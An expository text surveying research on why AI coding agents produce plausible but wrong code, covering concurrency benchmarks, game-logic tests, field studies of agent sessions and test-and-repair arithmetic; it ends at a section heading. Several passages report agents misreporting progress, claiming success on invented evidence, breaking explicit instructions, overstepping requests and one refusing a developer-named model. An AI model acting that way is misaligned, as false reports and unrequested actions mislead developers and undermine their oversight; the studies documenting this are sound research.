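Suppose a counter starts at 0 and two threads, A and B, each execute the line `count = count + 1` once. To run this line, which looks like a single action, each thread reads the counter and then writes back a number one higher. Because each thread reads before it writes, the four steps can happen in six possible orders.

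| First | Second | Third | Fourth | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reads 0 | A writes 1 | B reads 1 | B writes 2 | 2 |
| B reads 0 | B writes 1 | A reads 1 | A writes 2 | 2 |
| A reads 0 | B reads 0 | A writes 1 | B writes 1 | 1 |
| A reads 0 | B reads 0 | B writes 1 | A writes 1 | 1 |
| B reads 0 | A reads 0 | A writes 1 | B writes 1 | 1 |
| B reads 0 | A reads 0 | B writes 1 | A writes 1 | 1 |

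Only the first two orders give the right total. In the other four, both threads read 0 and one addition disappears, which programmers call a lost update. A lost update is a simple example of a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the order in which parallel threads run.

An ordinary test would probably still pass, because the six orders are far from equally likely. Each thread needs only a few billionths of a second for its two steps, so one thread usually finishes before the other begins. A test that runs the program once, or a hundred times, may produce only the correct total. The fault then appears on a busy server, where thousands of threads repeat these steps all day.

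The usual remedy is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. If each thread takes the lock before reading and releases it after writing, only the first two orders can occur. Locks can also cause deadlock. If thread A holds one lock and waits for a second, while thread B holds the second and waits for the first, neither thread ever continues.

Checking all the orders by hand soon becomes impossible. Two threads with m and n steps can interleave in

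C(m + n, m)

ways, which is 6 for two steps each and 184,756 for ten steps each. Three threads with ten steps each have more than 5 trillion possible orders. In the tests with swapped rooms, a model had one sequence of events to follow. Someone who writes parallel code has to make sure that the state comes out right for every sequence the machine could choose.

### Grading parallel programs by model checking

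Model checking explores all possible runs of a program, within set bounds, to find one that violates a rule. The checker controls which thread moves next. From the starting state, it lets one thread take a step, records the new state, and continues until the program ends or breaks a rule. Then it goes back to the last point where another thread could have moved and runs that thread instead. It can skip any state it has already visited, so it doesn't have to replay each order from the beginning. If it reaches a state in which every remaining thread is waiting for another, it has found a deadlock and can report the steps that led there.

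In *CONCUR* (March 2026), Huang, Mahmud and colleagues used a model checker called Java Pathfinder to grade parallel programs written by 23 language models. The benchmark has 115 Java problems, of which 43 come from a standard textbook and 72 are variations on them. Each problem fixes a small number of threads and repetitions, since bugs like the lost update show up with as few as two threads. The checker followed each program up to ten times as deep as a reference solution required, subject to a time limit.

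GPT-5 did best, with 77.4% of its programs passing on the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 67.8%, Gemini 3 Pro 66.1% and GPT-4o 60.0%. With three attempts per problem, GPT-5 solved 91.3% and GPT-4o solved 82.6%. But an ordinary test run may not be enough to identify a correct program among the three when race conditions are possible.

The paper's totals for first attempts are 77 race conditions, 68 deadlocks and 23 programs that never started a second thread. These totals don't match the figures for individual models, which add up to 71, 47 and 41. In both sets of figures, race conditions were more common than deadlocks, and both were much rarer than code that didn't compile. Code that didn't compile was the main problem for the weaker models.

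The oddest failures are programs that use only one thread. In one of them, the model wrote a vehicle-tracking class that stored positions in a thread-safe data structure, but never created any threads. Huang and colleagues judged that 19 of the 23 such programs they inspected were designed for use by several threads, so a reader who looks for the right constructs would find them all.

Some of the programs recorded as wrong may be correct. When the checker crashed or ran out of resources, the grading counted the program as wrong because the checker had been able to finish on the reference solution. This happened to 15 of Claude Opus 4.1's 37 failed programs and 4 of GPT-5's. If all of these programs were correct, both models would have solved 93 of the 115 problems, so the grading of these cases could account for the entire gap of almost 10 points between them.

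Huang and colleagues also read 115 of the programs that had passed the model checker and found that 9 were wrong. In one, two threads each created their own copy of an object they were supposed to share. This left no race to detect, but the program didn't do what the task required. A model checker can only detect violations of the rules it is given, and rules against deadlocks, races and crashes don't fully describe any task.

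As with web pages, resemblance to a correct solution was a poor measure of whether a program was correct. Zephyr, a small older model, solved only 4 of the 115 problems, yet its programs averaged 0.53 for structural similarity to the reference solutions, close to GPT-5's 0.58.

CONCUR tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so its scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would do on the same problems. Most of the problems are short and based on a book from 2006.

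### Proving that a race exists

The best evidence on a newer model comes from a different task and suggests the opposite. *Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) presents a logic for proving that a parallel program has a bug. The proof describes a particular order of steps that leads to the failure. A program called Rocq checks the proof, so a model can't produce a valid one for a bug it invented.

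The introductory example is a stack, a list in which threads add and remove items at the same end. To add an item, a thread reads the current list, builds a longer one and puts it in place with compare-and-set, an instruction that replaces a value only if it still equals an expected value. In a correct program, the expected value is the list that the thread read at the start, so the instruction fails if another thread has changed the list since then. The faulty version reads the list again just before the comparison and uses the result as the expected value. If another thread has added an item between the two reads, the comparison still succeeds and that item is lost.

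This is the same lost-update error, in code that uses the proper instruction and differs from a correct version by one argument. On a computer with eight processor cores, a small test program often had to run more than a thousand times before it failed.

Moine and colleagues first released the paper in July 2026, and a later version reports results for Claude Opus 5.5. They gave the model 34 short OCaml programs, each containing a race, and asked it to prove that the race exists. It found and proved the race in all three runs on each program. The average cost was $0.43 per program, and the average time for each group of programs was under a minute and a half. The model also proved the bug in every run on 23 further programs with deliberately damaged stacks, queues and similar structures.

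For comparison, the researchers ran each of the 34 programs 100 times under ThreadSanitizer, a tool that checks a running program for races. It reported a race in 31 of the programs, but for two of those it did so in fewer than 5% of the runs. In one of the programs it missed, two loop iterations write to the same place, but the standard settings happened to run them one after the other, so the race could not occur until someone changed a performance option.

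The model also searched Saturn, a published OCaml library of data structures for parallel programs, and found two bugs that nobody had reported. One makes the library return the wrong number of items in a table. Even with a script designed to provoke it, the error appears in about 1 run in 20,000. If a fault appears in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

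so a thousand runs of that script would have a chance of about 5% of exposing the bug. A 95% chance would take about 60,000 runs.

These results show that a late-2026 model can follow interleaved threads through dozens of steps, at least when a proof checker rejects its mistakes along the way. They don't show that it writes parallel code without races, because proving that a race exists takes only one bad order of execution, while a correct program has to be right in every order. The model also had the information that each of the 34 programs contained a race, but not where. The programs were at most 44 lines long and came from a widely used collection that may have been in its training data. The two bugs it found in Saturn are harder to attribute to such advantages, but Moine and colleagues don't report how many other bugs it missed there.

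### Rules that have to hold sixty times a second

Games combine the difficulties of position, time and changing state. A game engine updates the simulation in steps called ticks, often 60 times a second, and moves every object a little in each one. The programmer writes the code for a single tick, and its effects accumulate over the hundreds of ticks that the player sees.

One task in a benchmark called GameLogicBench is to write the controller of a guard who patrols a platform and jumps across a gap to confront visitors. The guard runs at 200 units per second and takes off with an upward speed of 400, and gravity changes the vertical speed by 980 units per second every second. On level ground, the jump lasts

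2 × 400 / 980 ≈ 0.82 seconds, or about 49 ticks,

and covers 200 × 0.82 ≈ 163 units. If the gap is 150 units wide, the guard has to take off within about 13 units of the edge, give or take the width of its body. From 40 units back it falls into the pit. The controller settles the outcome at take-off, but nothing visibly goes wrong until most of a second later. The engine measures height downwards, so the task gives the upward speed as −400, another sign convention of the sort that sent characters the wrong way in the strafing question.

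The guard must also cover at least 34% of its home platform on patrol, come within 130 units of any visitor it can see while standing on the ground, and spend no more than six seconds away from home when nobody is around. Towers block its view, and it must not report that it is chasing someone it can't see. A test that checks only the end of the run could miss a guard that ignored every visitor, because that guard could still finish standing safely at home.

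*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, September 2026) checks the game's rules at every tick. It has 72 tasks in Godot, an open-source game engine, each with 2 to 12 scenarios. The benchmark runs these with varying numbers, for a total of 1,451 test cases. The agent can see and run one example scenario, but not the ones used for grading. In one task, a character has to climb low steps from any direction. In the example, it approaches a step from one side. In a graded scenario, it approaches from the other side, and behind the step is a wall that it must not climb.

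The table shows the share of tasks solved by the four best models, all running in Claude Code.

| Model | One mechanic (21 tasks) | Several interacting mechanics (28 tasks) | Existing project (23 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.9% | 53.6% | 43.5% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 61.9% | 50.0% | 21.7% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1% | 35.7% | 34.8% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, August version | 52.4% | 39.3% | 34.8% | 41.7% |

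Most failures were in games that ran. Across 20 pairings of model and harness, 74.3% of the failed scenarios involved code that worked but broke a rule of the game. The agents rarely had trouble with the engine itself. They passed 88.8% of the scenarios that test correct use of its clock and physics, but only 53% to 59% of those in each of the three weakest categories:

- Commitment, which means sticking to a decision over many ticks, such as not switching back and forth between two targets.
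- Space, which includes routes, obstacles and reaching a moving object.
- Timing, which covers delays, cooldowns and actions that are allowed only within a short window.

Under one timing rule, the character that climbs steps must wait 0.1 seconds (six ticks at 60 ticks per second) after losing contact with the ground before it starts to fall, so that walking down a small ledge feels solid. Code that applies gravity immediately breaks this rule, but the character still walks, jumps and lands.

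Claude Opus 5 did much better than average in the weak categories, scoring 74.6% on commitment, 78.3% on space and 78.7% on timing. It passed every engine scenario. It solved only about half of the tasks, so many of the games it failed on probably worked except in one or two situations.

Che and colleagues also measured what weaker tests would have missed. For 36 of the tasks, they made 666 faulty versions of correct solutions, each with one required ability removed. When they checked only the final state of each run, 236 (35.4%) passed. When they checked every tick but ran only the example scenario that agents can see, 508 (76.3%) passed. The pattern was similar for 488 of the agents' own solutions that the full tests rejected. Of these, 64 would have passed a check of the final state and 418 would have passed the example scenario, so passing the example is weak evidence that an agent's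 code is correct.

Good tests of this kind are hard to write, even for specialists. The first version of the benchmark's checks accepted 127 of the 666 faulty programs, and the researchers noticed only because they had made those programs faulty on purpose.

The ranking of models is less certain than the overall findings, because most results come from a single run. When Che and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-Max three times, it solved 62.5% of the tasks at least once but only 27.8% all three times. The harness also made an unusually large difference, as the same model solved 44.4% of tasks in Claude Code and 26.4% in Codex. Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models came out too late to be included.

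### Building and repairing whole games

*SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) is a larger benchmark, with 247 tasks derived from 41 complete games that the team made in Godot. In some tasks the agent builds a game from a short brief, a full design document or an unfinished project. In others it repairs a game with injected bugs or moves a game to another engine, Unity. The scores in the table are points out of 100, not shares of games that work. Claude Opus 5 came first in every kind of task.

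| Task | Claude Opus 5 | Second of six models | Lowest of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build from a short brief | 50.4 | 39.0 | 27.0 |
| Build from a design document | 59.7 | 52.7 | 37.4 |
| Complete an unfinished project | 54.1 | 43.1 | 34.4 |
| Repair bugs | 83.5 | 58.1 | 26.1 |
| Move the game to Unity | 72.4 | 59.9 | 44.3 |

To test games that agents have built in different ways, the researchers require each agent to label certain objects, such as the player, hazards and goals. A program then plays the game and records positions, contacts and changes in health or score. It can detect, for instance, that a player walks through a row of spikes unharmed, even though the spikes look right on screen. The program also runs each game without any input, and gives no credit for a goal that the game reaches by itself.

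Claude Opus 5's games looked better than they worked. For games built from a short brief, it scored 69.2 on appearance and 27.6 on mechanics, which covers contacts, progress and changes of state. The mechanics score is probably too low, because part of it comes from replaying button presses recorded in the original game, with the original timing, and an agent given only a short brief could design its levels differently. But the score rose only to 33.0 when the agent had the full design document.

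The repair tasks involve more conventional state tracking. In typical bugs, the game fails to reset a value between levels, or a change to a mechanism updated the code that writes a value but not the code that reads it. The bug report describes what a player would notice and names no files. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.2 on restoring the broken behaviour, while MiniMax-M3 scored 35.3. All six models scored 96 or more on preserving routes through the game that already worked, so the weaker models mostly failed to fix the bug but seldom broke those routes.

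Chen, Wei and colleagues classified the problems in games written by three of the models. Missing requirements were the most common problem for GPT-5.6 Luna (56.4%) and Claude Opus 5 (36.9%), while errors in the game's logic were the most common for GLM-5.3 Flash (52.2%). A person with a checklist can notice a missing feature more easily than one that behaves wrongly under certain conditions.

Watching the game is an unreliable way to find such errors. On 1,200 behaviours that people had labelled correct or defective, the program that plays the games and reads their internal state detected 94.3% of the defects, while a model that judged from video detected 75.4%.

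Some results for the same generation of models are much better. In GameXpert-Bench, graders checked features and events across 15 models and found that 5.3% had code present but failed or only partly worked when the game ran. The rate was 17.3% for Seed-2.1-pro, 0.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for Claude Fable 5. Across all 15 models, more than half of these cases came from games that crashed or did not load. The average score was 60.1 for 3D games and 65.9 for 2D games, and 14 of the 15 models scored lower on 3D games.

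Claude Opus 5's figure of 0.9% on GameXpert-Bench and its 47% failure rate on GameLogicBench measure different things. GameXpert-Bench records whether each feature can be made to work during play, in a game the model designed itself. GameLogicBench sets exact rules in advance, checks them at every tick, and varies the layout and timing to find situations where the game breaks them. A guard that jumps the gap in one yard would count as a working feature in GameXpert-Bench, but could still fail GameLogicBench by falling into the pit in a yard with a wider gap.

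## Why plausible but wrong suggestions recur

The game benchmarks fix every rule before an agent starts, but in everyday work developers often settle the details as they go and correct the agent when it does something they didn't want. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 such sessions from 1,639 code projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. About 60% took place in a code editor and the rest on the command line.

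GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and recorded each time a developer had corrected the agent or objected, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it discarded the records that the quotations didn't support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts read 200 of these and accepted 93% as real breakdowns. GPT-5.4 then labelled what had gone wrong in each breakdown. A breakdown could have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

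| What the agent did | Share of breakdowns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | Built infinite scrolling instead of numbered pages |
| Misreported its progress | 23% | Announced a successful upload that had failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Broke the build or the project's tests |
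| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | Blamed the cache for a fault in one file |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% | Edited code in reply to a question |
| Ran a malformed command | 3% | Used a wrong path |

The method finds only errors that developers objected to in writing. If a developer quietly fixes a small bug, or never notices it, the log contains no objection. The table therefore probably undercounts faulty code relative to violated instructions, which people tend to complain about. The developers also chose to make their logs public, so they may not be typical.

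The logs are weaker evidence of why agents fail. GPT-5.4 labelled the causes, and its labels matched two experts' final decision in 72% of a sample. The experts had initially agreed in only 65%. The most common label, given to 36% of breakdowns, was "instruction-following failure", which mostly restates the problem. For another 27%, the model could not infer a cause from the conversation. Explaining the failures also requires theory and better-controlled tests.

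### Guessing scores better than admitting doubt

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

They trace such answers to both stages of training. For the first stage, they imagine using the model to sort true statements from false ones, by accepting a statement whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Half of the statements are true and half are randomly chosen errors. If the sorting is wrong at a rate m, the model's own rate of producing errors is at least

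2m − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data, and is normally small after the first stage. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small too. If the training data contain no trace of the birthdays in question, the sorting is close to a coin toss, m is close to ½, and nearly every date the model produces will be wrong. By a related argument, if a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

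A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and the second stage of training could teach it to. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of doubt. A guess that is right with probability p then earns p points on average, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer cost three points, a guess would earn

p − 3(1 − p),

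which is positive only when p is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising doubt, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh them.

The paper's examples are simple counting questions and facts such as birthdays. Applying its argument to code is therefore an inference, but the argument fits well. A wrong repair scores the same as no repair on hidden tests, so an agent trained on them is not penalized for submitting a doubtful one. A model also can't work out a project's private conventions from patterns in other people's code, just as it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's birthdays.

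*OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a commentary in The Algorithmic Bridge, objects that the idea isn't new, and Kalai and colleagues credit earlier researchers with noticing the problem of right-or-wrong grading. Santosh Vempala, one of the four authors, described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk (Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). The version published in Nature in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, distinguishes one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors in the first stage, from recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not.

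### Gaps in the request

Suppose a developer asks for code that charges customers once a month, but doesn't say when to charge someone who joined on 31 January 2026. February has no 31st day, so JavaScript's built-in date functions move the charge to 3 March, while many date libraries choose 28 February. An assistant can write either version without mentioning the choice, and both work for a customer who joined on the 10th.

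In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, when the agent misread what the developer wanted, the request had left out something important in 44% of cases. The agent typically filled the gap with something reasonable. It may tend to choose whatever is most common in its training text, since the first stage of training rewards likely continuations, but the session logs can't confirm this. They also don't show that a fuller request would have prevented the error.

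Some experiments in earlier sections come closer to testing this. Phi-4 did better on realistic calendar questions when the prompt spelled out the conventions and the answer format, and three stronger models did better on the coloured blocks when the prompt defined each relation. These models had struggled partly because nobody had stated the conventions. But these were test questions, and a developer may not know which conventions to spell out until they see the wrong code.

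Coding assistants can also follow common practice instead of the request, even when the request is complete. Developers who asked for a minimal script sometimes got extra checks for data they had already validated. One agent refused to use a model that the developer had named, apparently because its own knowledge was out of date. But GPT-5.4 labelled such defaults as the cause of only 5% of the broken instructions, and attributed 74% to a general failure to follow instructions. Judging by these labels, defaults explain misread requests better than they explain broken instructions.

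### When expectations override the prompt

A model can get a fact wrong even when the prompt states it. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the complete state of a small software system, the code of one operation, and a call to that operation. The models had to predict the message the system would return and every change to its state. A program ran the same call to produce the correct answer.

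In one case, the call marked task T-002 as completed. The prompt listed the task as "in progress" with an empty completion time, but DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that the call would leave the state unchanged and return an error because the task was already completed. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrongly predicted that the task was waiting for another task, and MiniMax-M2.7 wrongly predicted that it didn't exist.

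Another call added three wildlife sightings, recorded about 11.6 days apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within one minute of each other. GPT-5.4, Gemini and GLM-5 rejected them because they treated latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid, although the valid range is −90 to 90. The code contained none of the rules the models cited. On a third call, which returned a piece of equipment, four models gave the item the same plausible status, which was not in the code either.

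Liu and colleagues infer that the models relied on what such software usually does. For example, task managers often refuse to complete a task twice. The models' agreement on the equipment supports this explanation, but a few examples can't establish it. A better test would keep the logic and change the names, much as Rodionov and colleagues did when they swapped furniture labels. The drop in gpt-oss-120b's score on sliding objects is experimental evidence that familiar names can interfere with a model's use of stated facts, though only for one model and one kind of question.

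Across the 400 samples in EnvSimBench, the models predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time when nothing should change, but only 10% to 23% of the time when something should. About a quarter of the failures with three or more changes involved a value such as a clock reading, which a model can't know without running the code, so not all of the low scores reflect bad reasoning. Turning on reasoning mode made little difference for most models. Overall state scores ranged from 32.5% to 42.3% without it and from 39.0% to 43.5% with it.

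### The right function and the wrong change

In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 16,758 runs of bug-repairing agents with the reference repair for each bug. They checked whether the agent reached each of three stages: opening the right files, reading the right functions and editing them. They counted a stage as reached if the agent covered at least half of the files or functions that the reference repair changes.

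The table shows where unsuccessful runs in the SWE-Agent harness first failed. PolyBench Verified contains bugs from projects in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

| Where the run fell short | GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-8B, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5, PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the files | 6.7% | 41.1% | 18.8% |
| Reading the functions | 4.3% | 11.1% | 41.3% |
| Choosing which functions to edit | 20.9% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
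| Writing the correct change | 68.1% | 45.5% | 31.2% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the five stronger models edited the right functions but wrote the wrong change in 64.7% to 69.1% of their failures. On PolyBench Verified, the same models did so in 21% to 33% of their failures, because they more often missed the relevant files or functions. The higher rates therefore apply better to well-known Python projects than to programming in general.

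An experiment with GPT-5 supports the result for SWE-bench Verified. Whenever the agent opened a file that the reference repair changes, the harness confirmed that the file was relevant. This raised the share of solved tasks from 66.0% to 70.6%, so confirming the location eliminated only a small share of the failures.

Kim and colleagues examined 914 failures in which agents had reached the right functions. In 29% of them, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived in the final version. In another 11%, it wrote something close to the reference repair and later overwrote or damaged it. Five of these agents had at some point produced exactly the reference repair, and all five intermediate versions passed the tests when the researchers submitted them.

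The 914 failures include runs by two weak models, and the pattern was less common in GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, at 31% to 33% compared with 40% overall. Long runs had more of the repeated, fruitless editing but were no more likely to lose a nearly correct repair, so a long history doesn't explain the lost repairs.

A wrong edit to the right file often treats a symptom rather than the cause. Mehtiyev and Assunção read the best agents' attempts at the twelve small bugs that none of the 19 agents they studied solved. The agents found the right file every time and edited it in ten of the twelve cases. The researchers attributed ten of the failures to poor judgement about where or how widely to intervene, as with the Matplotlib bug. For example, if one function passes a value to another that handles it badly, an agent might adjust the first function, but the second will still fail for every other part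 of the program that uses it. The symptom in the bug report disappears, and the agent's own tests pass. This diagnosis comes from reading a few runs, and nobody has tested whether the agents would have fixed the bugs if told where the cause lay.

### Errors that begin early

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced how errors develop in 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks. The runs used seven models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three harnesses. Of these runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the analysis of each run, and two people checked the full record and decided the labels.

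The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, recovery became impossible around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16. Within a single run, the gap between the error and the point of no recovery was typically only one step. There was no gap in 39% of failed runs, and the gap was more than ten steps in 239 runs.

In one of these tasks, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, so GPT-5 assumed it had worked. It built the whole site in the wrong folder and got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository. The current folder is part of a command-line session's state, and GPT-5 had lost track of it after a single command.

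Zhao and colleagues attribute 58% of the decisive errors to information that the agent had, or could easily have checked, but ignored or misread. The largest group, 31% of all failures, began with a false assumption like GPT-5's. In another 15% the agent neglected a stated requirement. Missing knowledge accounted for 24%. The proportions varied between models and harnesses, but misused information was the largest category in all 21 combinations.

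Early errors don't always ruin a run. Of the successful runs, 71% contained at least one error that the agent corrected, usually within about five steps. Signs of trouble appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones before recovery became impossible. Part of this difference comes from the method. The researchers identified decisive errors in hindsight, and by definition no agent recovered from the ones in failed runs. Some errors may also be easier to correct because they produce clearer messages.

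Only 18% of the agents stopped soon after recovery became impossible. Another 24% kept trying to fix the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success based on invented evidence, and 84% of these inventions began at or after the point where recovery became impossible. We would expect this if training rewards giving an answer over admitting failure, but the study didn't vary the training, so it can't show that training is the cause.

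One reason errors persist is that models make more mistakes when their input contains their own earlier ones, as Sinha and colleagues showed by experiment. Developers can also prolong an error by building on it in later requests. Tang and colleagues found breakdowns in 52% of the sessions that followed a session with a breakdown in the same project, compared with 34% of other sessions. This pattern could also arise because some projects are harder for agents.

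### Why the code still reads well

A program that checks whether two room bookings clash might contain this line:

`return a.start <= b.end and b.start <= a.end`

If one meeting runs from 10:00 to 11:00 and the next from 11:00 to 12:00, an overlap check that uses `<=` reports a clash, while one that uses `<` does not. Both versions are short, conventional and easy to read. The `<=` version is right only if the room needs to be empty between meetings, and a reader can't tell whether it does without knowing the building's rules.

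Models learn to write clear names, tidy structure and sensible comments because these patterns recur throughout the training text. The rule for this building may not appear there at all, so a model can write the line just as fluently when it has the rule wrong. Clumsy code is sometimes a sign that a human author didn't understand the problem, but reviewers who rely on that sign will miss errors in fluent code.

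EnvSimBench shows that models can predict a system's message correctly while getting the resulting state wrong. On samples with five changes to the state, GLM-5 predicted the message exactly in 90% of cases but the state in only 2%. For four of the seven models, at least half of the wrong states on samples with three or more changes came with a fully correct message, so someone who read only the message would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

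An agent's summary of its work can mislead in the same way. In some of the false progress reports in the field study, agents described interface features as working just before the developer found that they weren't. In more than a quarter of all the false reports, the agent also broke an instruction, saying it had met a condition when it had not.

None of these studies measured how often human reviewers overlook errors in fluent code compared with clumsy code. It is reasonable to infer from how the errors look that fluency itself misleads reviewers, but the size of the effect is unknown.

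### What better models have changed

Tang and colleagues found that developers' objections per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Faulty code and misdiagnosed projects made up a shrinking share of the breakdowns, while broken instructions and false progress reports made up a growing share. The latter two didn't necessarily become more frequent, because the total was falling. These changes can't be credited to better models alone, since the mix of tools and tasks also changed over the period.

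Tang and colleagues offer the plausible conjecture that training has improved what is easiest to score. A test can show whether code runs, but it is harder to check automatically whether an agent left a file alone when asked or described its work honestly.

The gap between Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified shows that stronger models are better at finding the relevant code, at least in familiar projects. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 solved nearly all the tasks it attempted on that benchmark. Guessing has also become less common. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, but still does so sometimes. There are no comparable figures for late-2026 models on false assumptions or on expectations that override the prompt.

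Newer models still have trouble making separate changes fit together. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) tested five models on 171 tasks that require coordinated changes to at least two code repositories. In one task, a login service merged several cookies into a single line, and the gateway that received them expected a single line. Fixing the fault required changing both, so that the login service kept the cookies separate and the gateway accepted them separately.

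GPT-6.1 Sol did best, solving 58.5% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 50.3%. Mismatched changes across repositories were the most common cause of failure, accounting for 44% of Sol's failures and 41% of Sonnet's. Each change can look correct to someone who reviews one repository at a time. When Sol had to change only one repository but could still read the other, it solved 64.5% of the tasks. The improvement is modest, and these tasks also involve less work, so coordination is only part of what makes the full tasks hard.

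## Compiling, running and testing as a check

An agent that has changed two repositories can start both services and check whether login still works. The result gives it information that was in neither the request nor the model's training. How much this helps depends on which errors the check can detect and how well the agent fixes them.

### One pass through the loop

Take the monthly billing code again, and suppose the developer wants a customer who joined on the 31st to pay on the last day of every month. The assistant first writes a line of Python that computes the next charge from the previous one:

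`next_charge = last_charge.replace(month=last_charge.month + 1)`

The next step is compiling, which translates the code into a form the machine can run. Python does this automatically when it loads a file, and it accepts the line because the grammar is correct. The assistant then runs the code on two test dates and compares the results with the expected ones. For 10 March 2026 it gets 10 April, which is correct. For 31 January the program stops with an error because there is no 31 February. The assistant reads the error message, which identifies the line and the reason, and fixes the code so that it uses the last day of the next month when that month is too short. Both tests now pass, so the assistant stops.

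The repaired code still has two faults. In December it tries to use month 13 and crashes, so somebody will notice. The second fault is harder to notice because it doesn't cause a crash. The code works from the previous charge, so the customer who paid on 28 February pays next on 28 March, and on the 28th of every month after that. The program stores only the date of the last charge, so it has no record that this customer joined on the 31st.

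A test covering two consecutive months would expose the fault if the expected date is 31 March. But an assistant that got the rule wrong in the code may well put 28 March in the test too, and then the test would pass.

### What each check can detect

A unit test runs one small part of a program on a chosen input. A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program has a stated property, written so that another program can check it. The table compares these with the other common checks.

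| Check | What it examines | What it can detect | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The text of the program | Broken grammar and, in many languages, undefined names and mismatched types | The drift from the 31st to the 28th |
| Unit test | One run on a chosen input | A crash or wrong result on that input | The crash in December, if no test uses that month |
| Rendered page | The layout at one screen size | Elements that overlap or run off the screen | A row of cards that fits a laptop but not a phone |
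| Model checker | Every order in which threads can run, within set bounds | Race conditions and deadlocks | Threads that each use their own copy of an object they should share, as in one of the CONCUR programs |
| Formal proof | Every input the theorem covers | Any violation of the stated property | A wrong result that the property doesn't mention |

A model checker or a proof covers far more runs than a unit test, but the developer still has to supply the rule about the 31st.

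### The arithmetic of repair

A simple model shows what matters most in the loop. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a share e of an assistant's work is wrong, that a check catches a share d of the errors, and that a repair fixes a share r of those caught. The share that stays wrong is

e(1 − d·r).

With e = 0.30, d = 0.8 and r = 0.5, this comes to 0.18. If the tests share the code's mistakes and d falls to 0.2, it comes to 0.27.

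Between the first case and the second, the total share of wrong work rises by half, but the share of silent misses quadruples. A silent miss is wrong work that an agent submits as finished without noticing the error. In the first case, silent misses make up 0.06 of the work, and another 0.12 is known to be wrong because it still fails a test. In the second, silent misses make up 0.24 and known failures 0.03.

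More rounds of repair help only with the errors that the check can see. After k rounds, the share still wrong is

e[(1 − d) + d(1 − r)ᵏ],

which approaches e(1 − d) as k grows. With d = 0.8, three rounds reduce the errors to 0.09, and no number of rounds gets them below 0.06. With d = 0.2, the floor is 0.24. Real loops probably do worse than this, since the errors that survive one repair tend to be the harder ones.

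Checks also raise false alarms. If a check flags a share f of the correct work, and the attempted repair breaks a share b of what it flags, the loop adds

(1 − e)·f·b

to the errors. With f = 0.1 and b = 0.2, that is 0.014, a small price for a check that catches 80% of the errors. But with d = 0.2, each 100 pieces of work produce six true alarms and seven false ones. If half the needless repairs then broke something, the final share of wrong work would be 0.305, slightly more than if the assistant had never run the check.

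### Estimating how many errors the tests catch

The 666 deliberately broken games in GameLogicBench give measured values for d. The first version of the benchmark's checks accepted 127 of them, so d was 0.81. Checking only how each run ended gives 0.65. People who knew every rule wrote the one example scenario that agents can see, but it gives 0.24, close to the pessimistic case above.

On the agents' own failed solutions, the visible example had a d of just 0.14, partly because the agents could run the example while they worked and had presumably already fixed many of the errors it could expose.

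When a model writes tests for its own code, d can be zero. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, it was zero for the final repairs of the twelve small bugs that no agent solved. Because this result covers only failures, it doesn't show how well such tests work on average.

A developer can estimate d for a project as GameLogicBench does, by deliberately breaking correct code and counting how many of the broken versions the tests reject. For the billing code, one such version would not keep the joining date. If the tests still pass, they need a case that runs from January to March.

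### Repairing code from error messages

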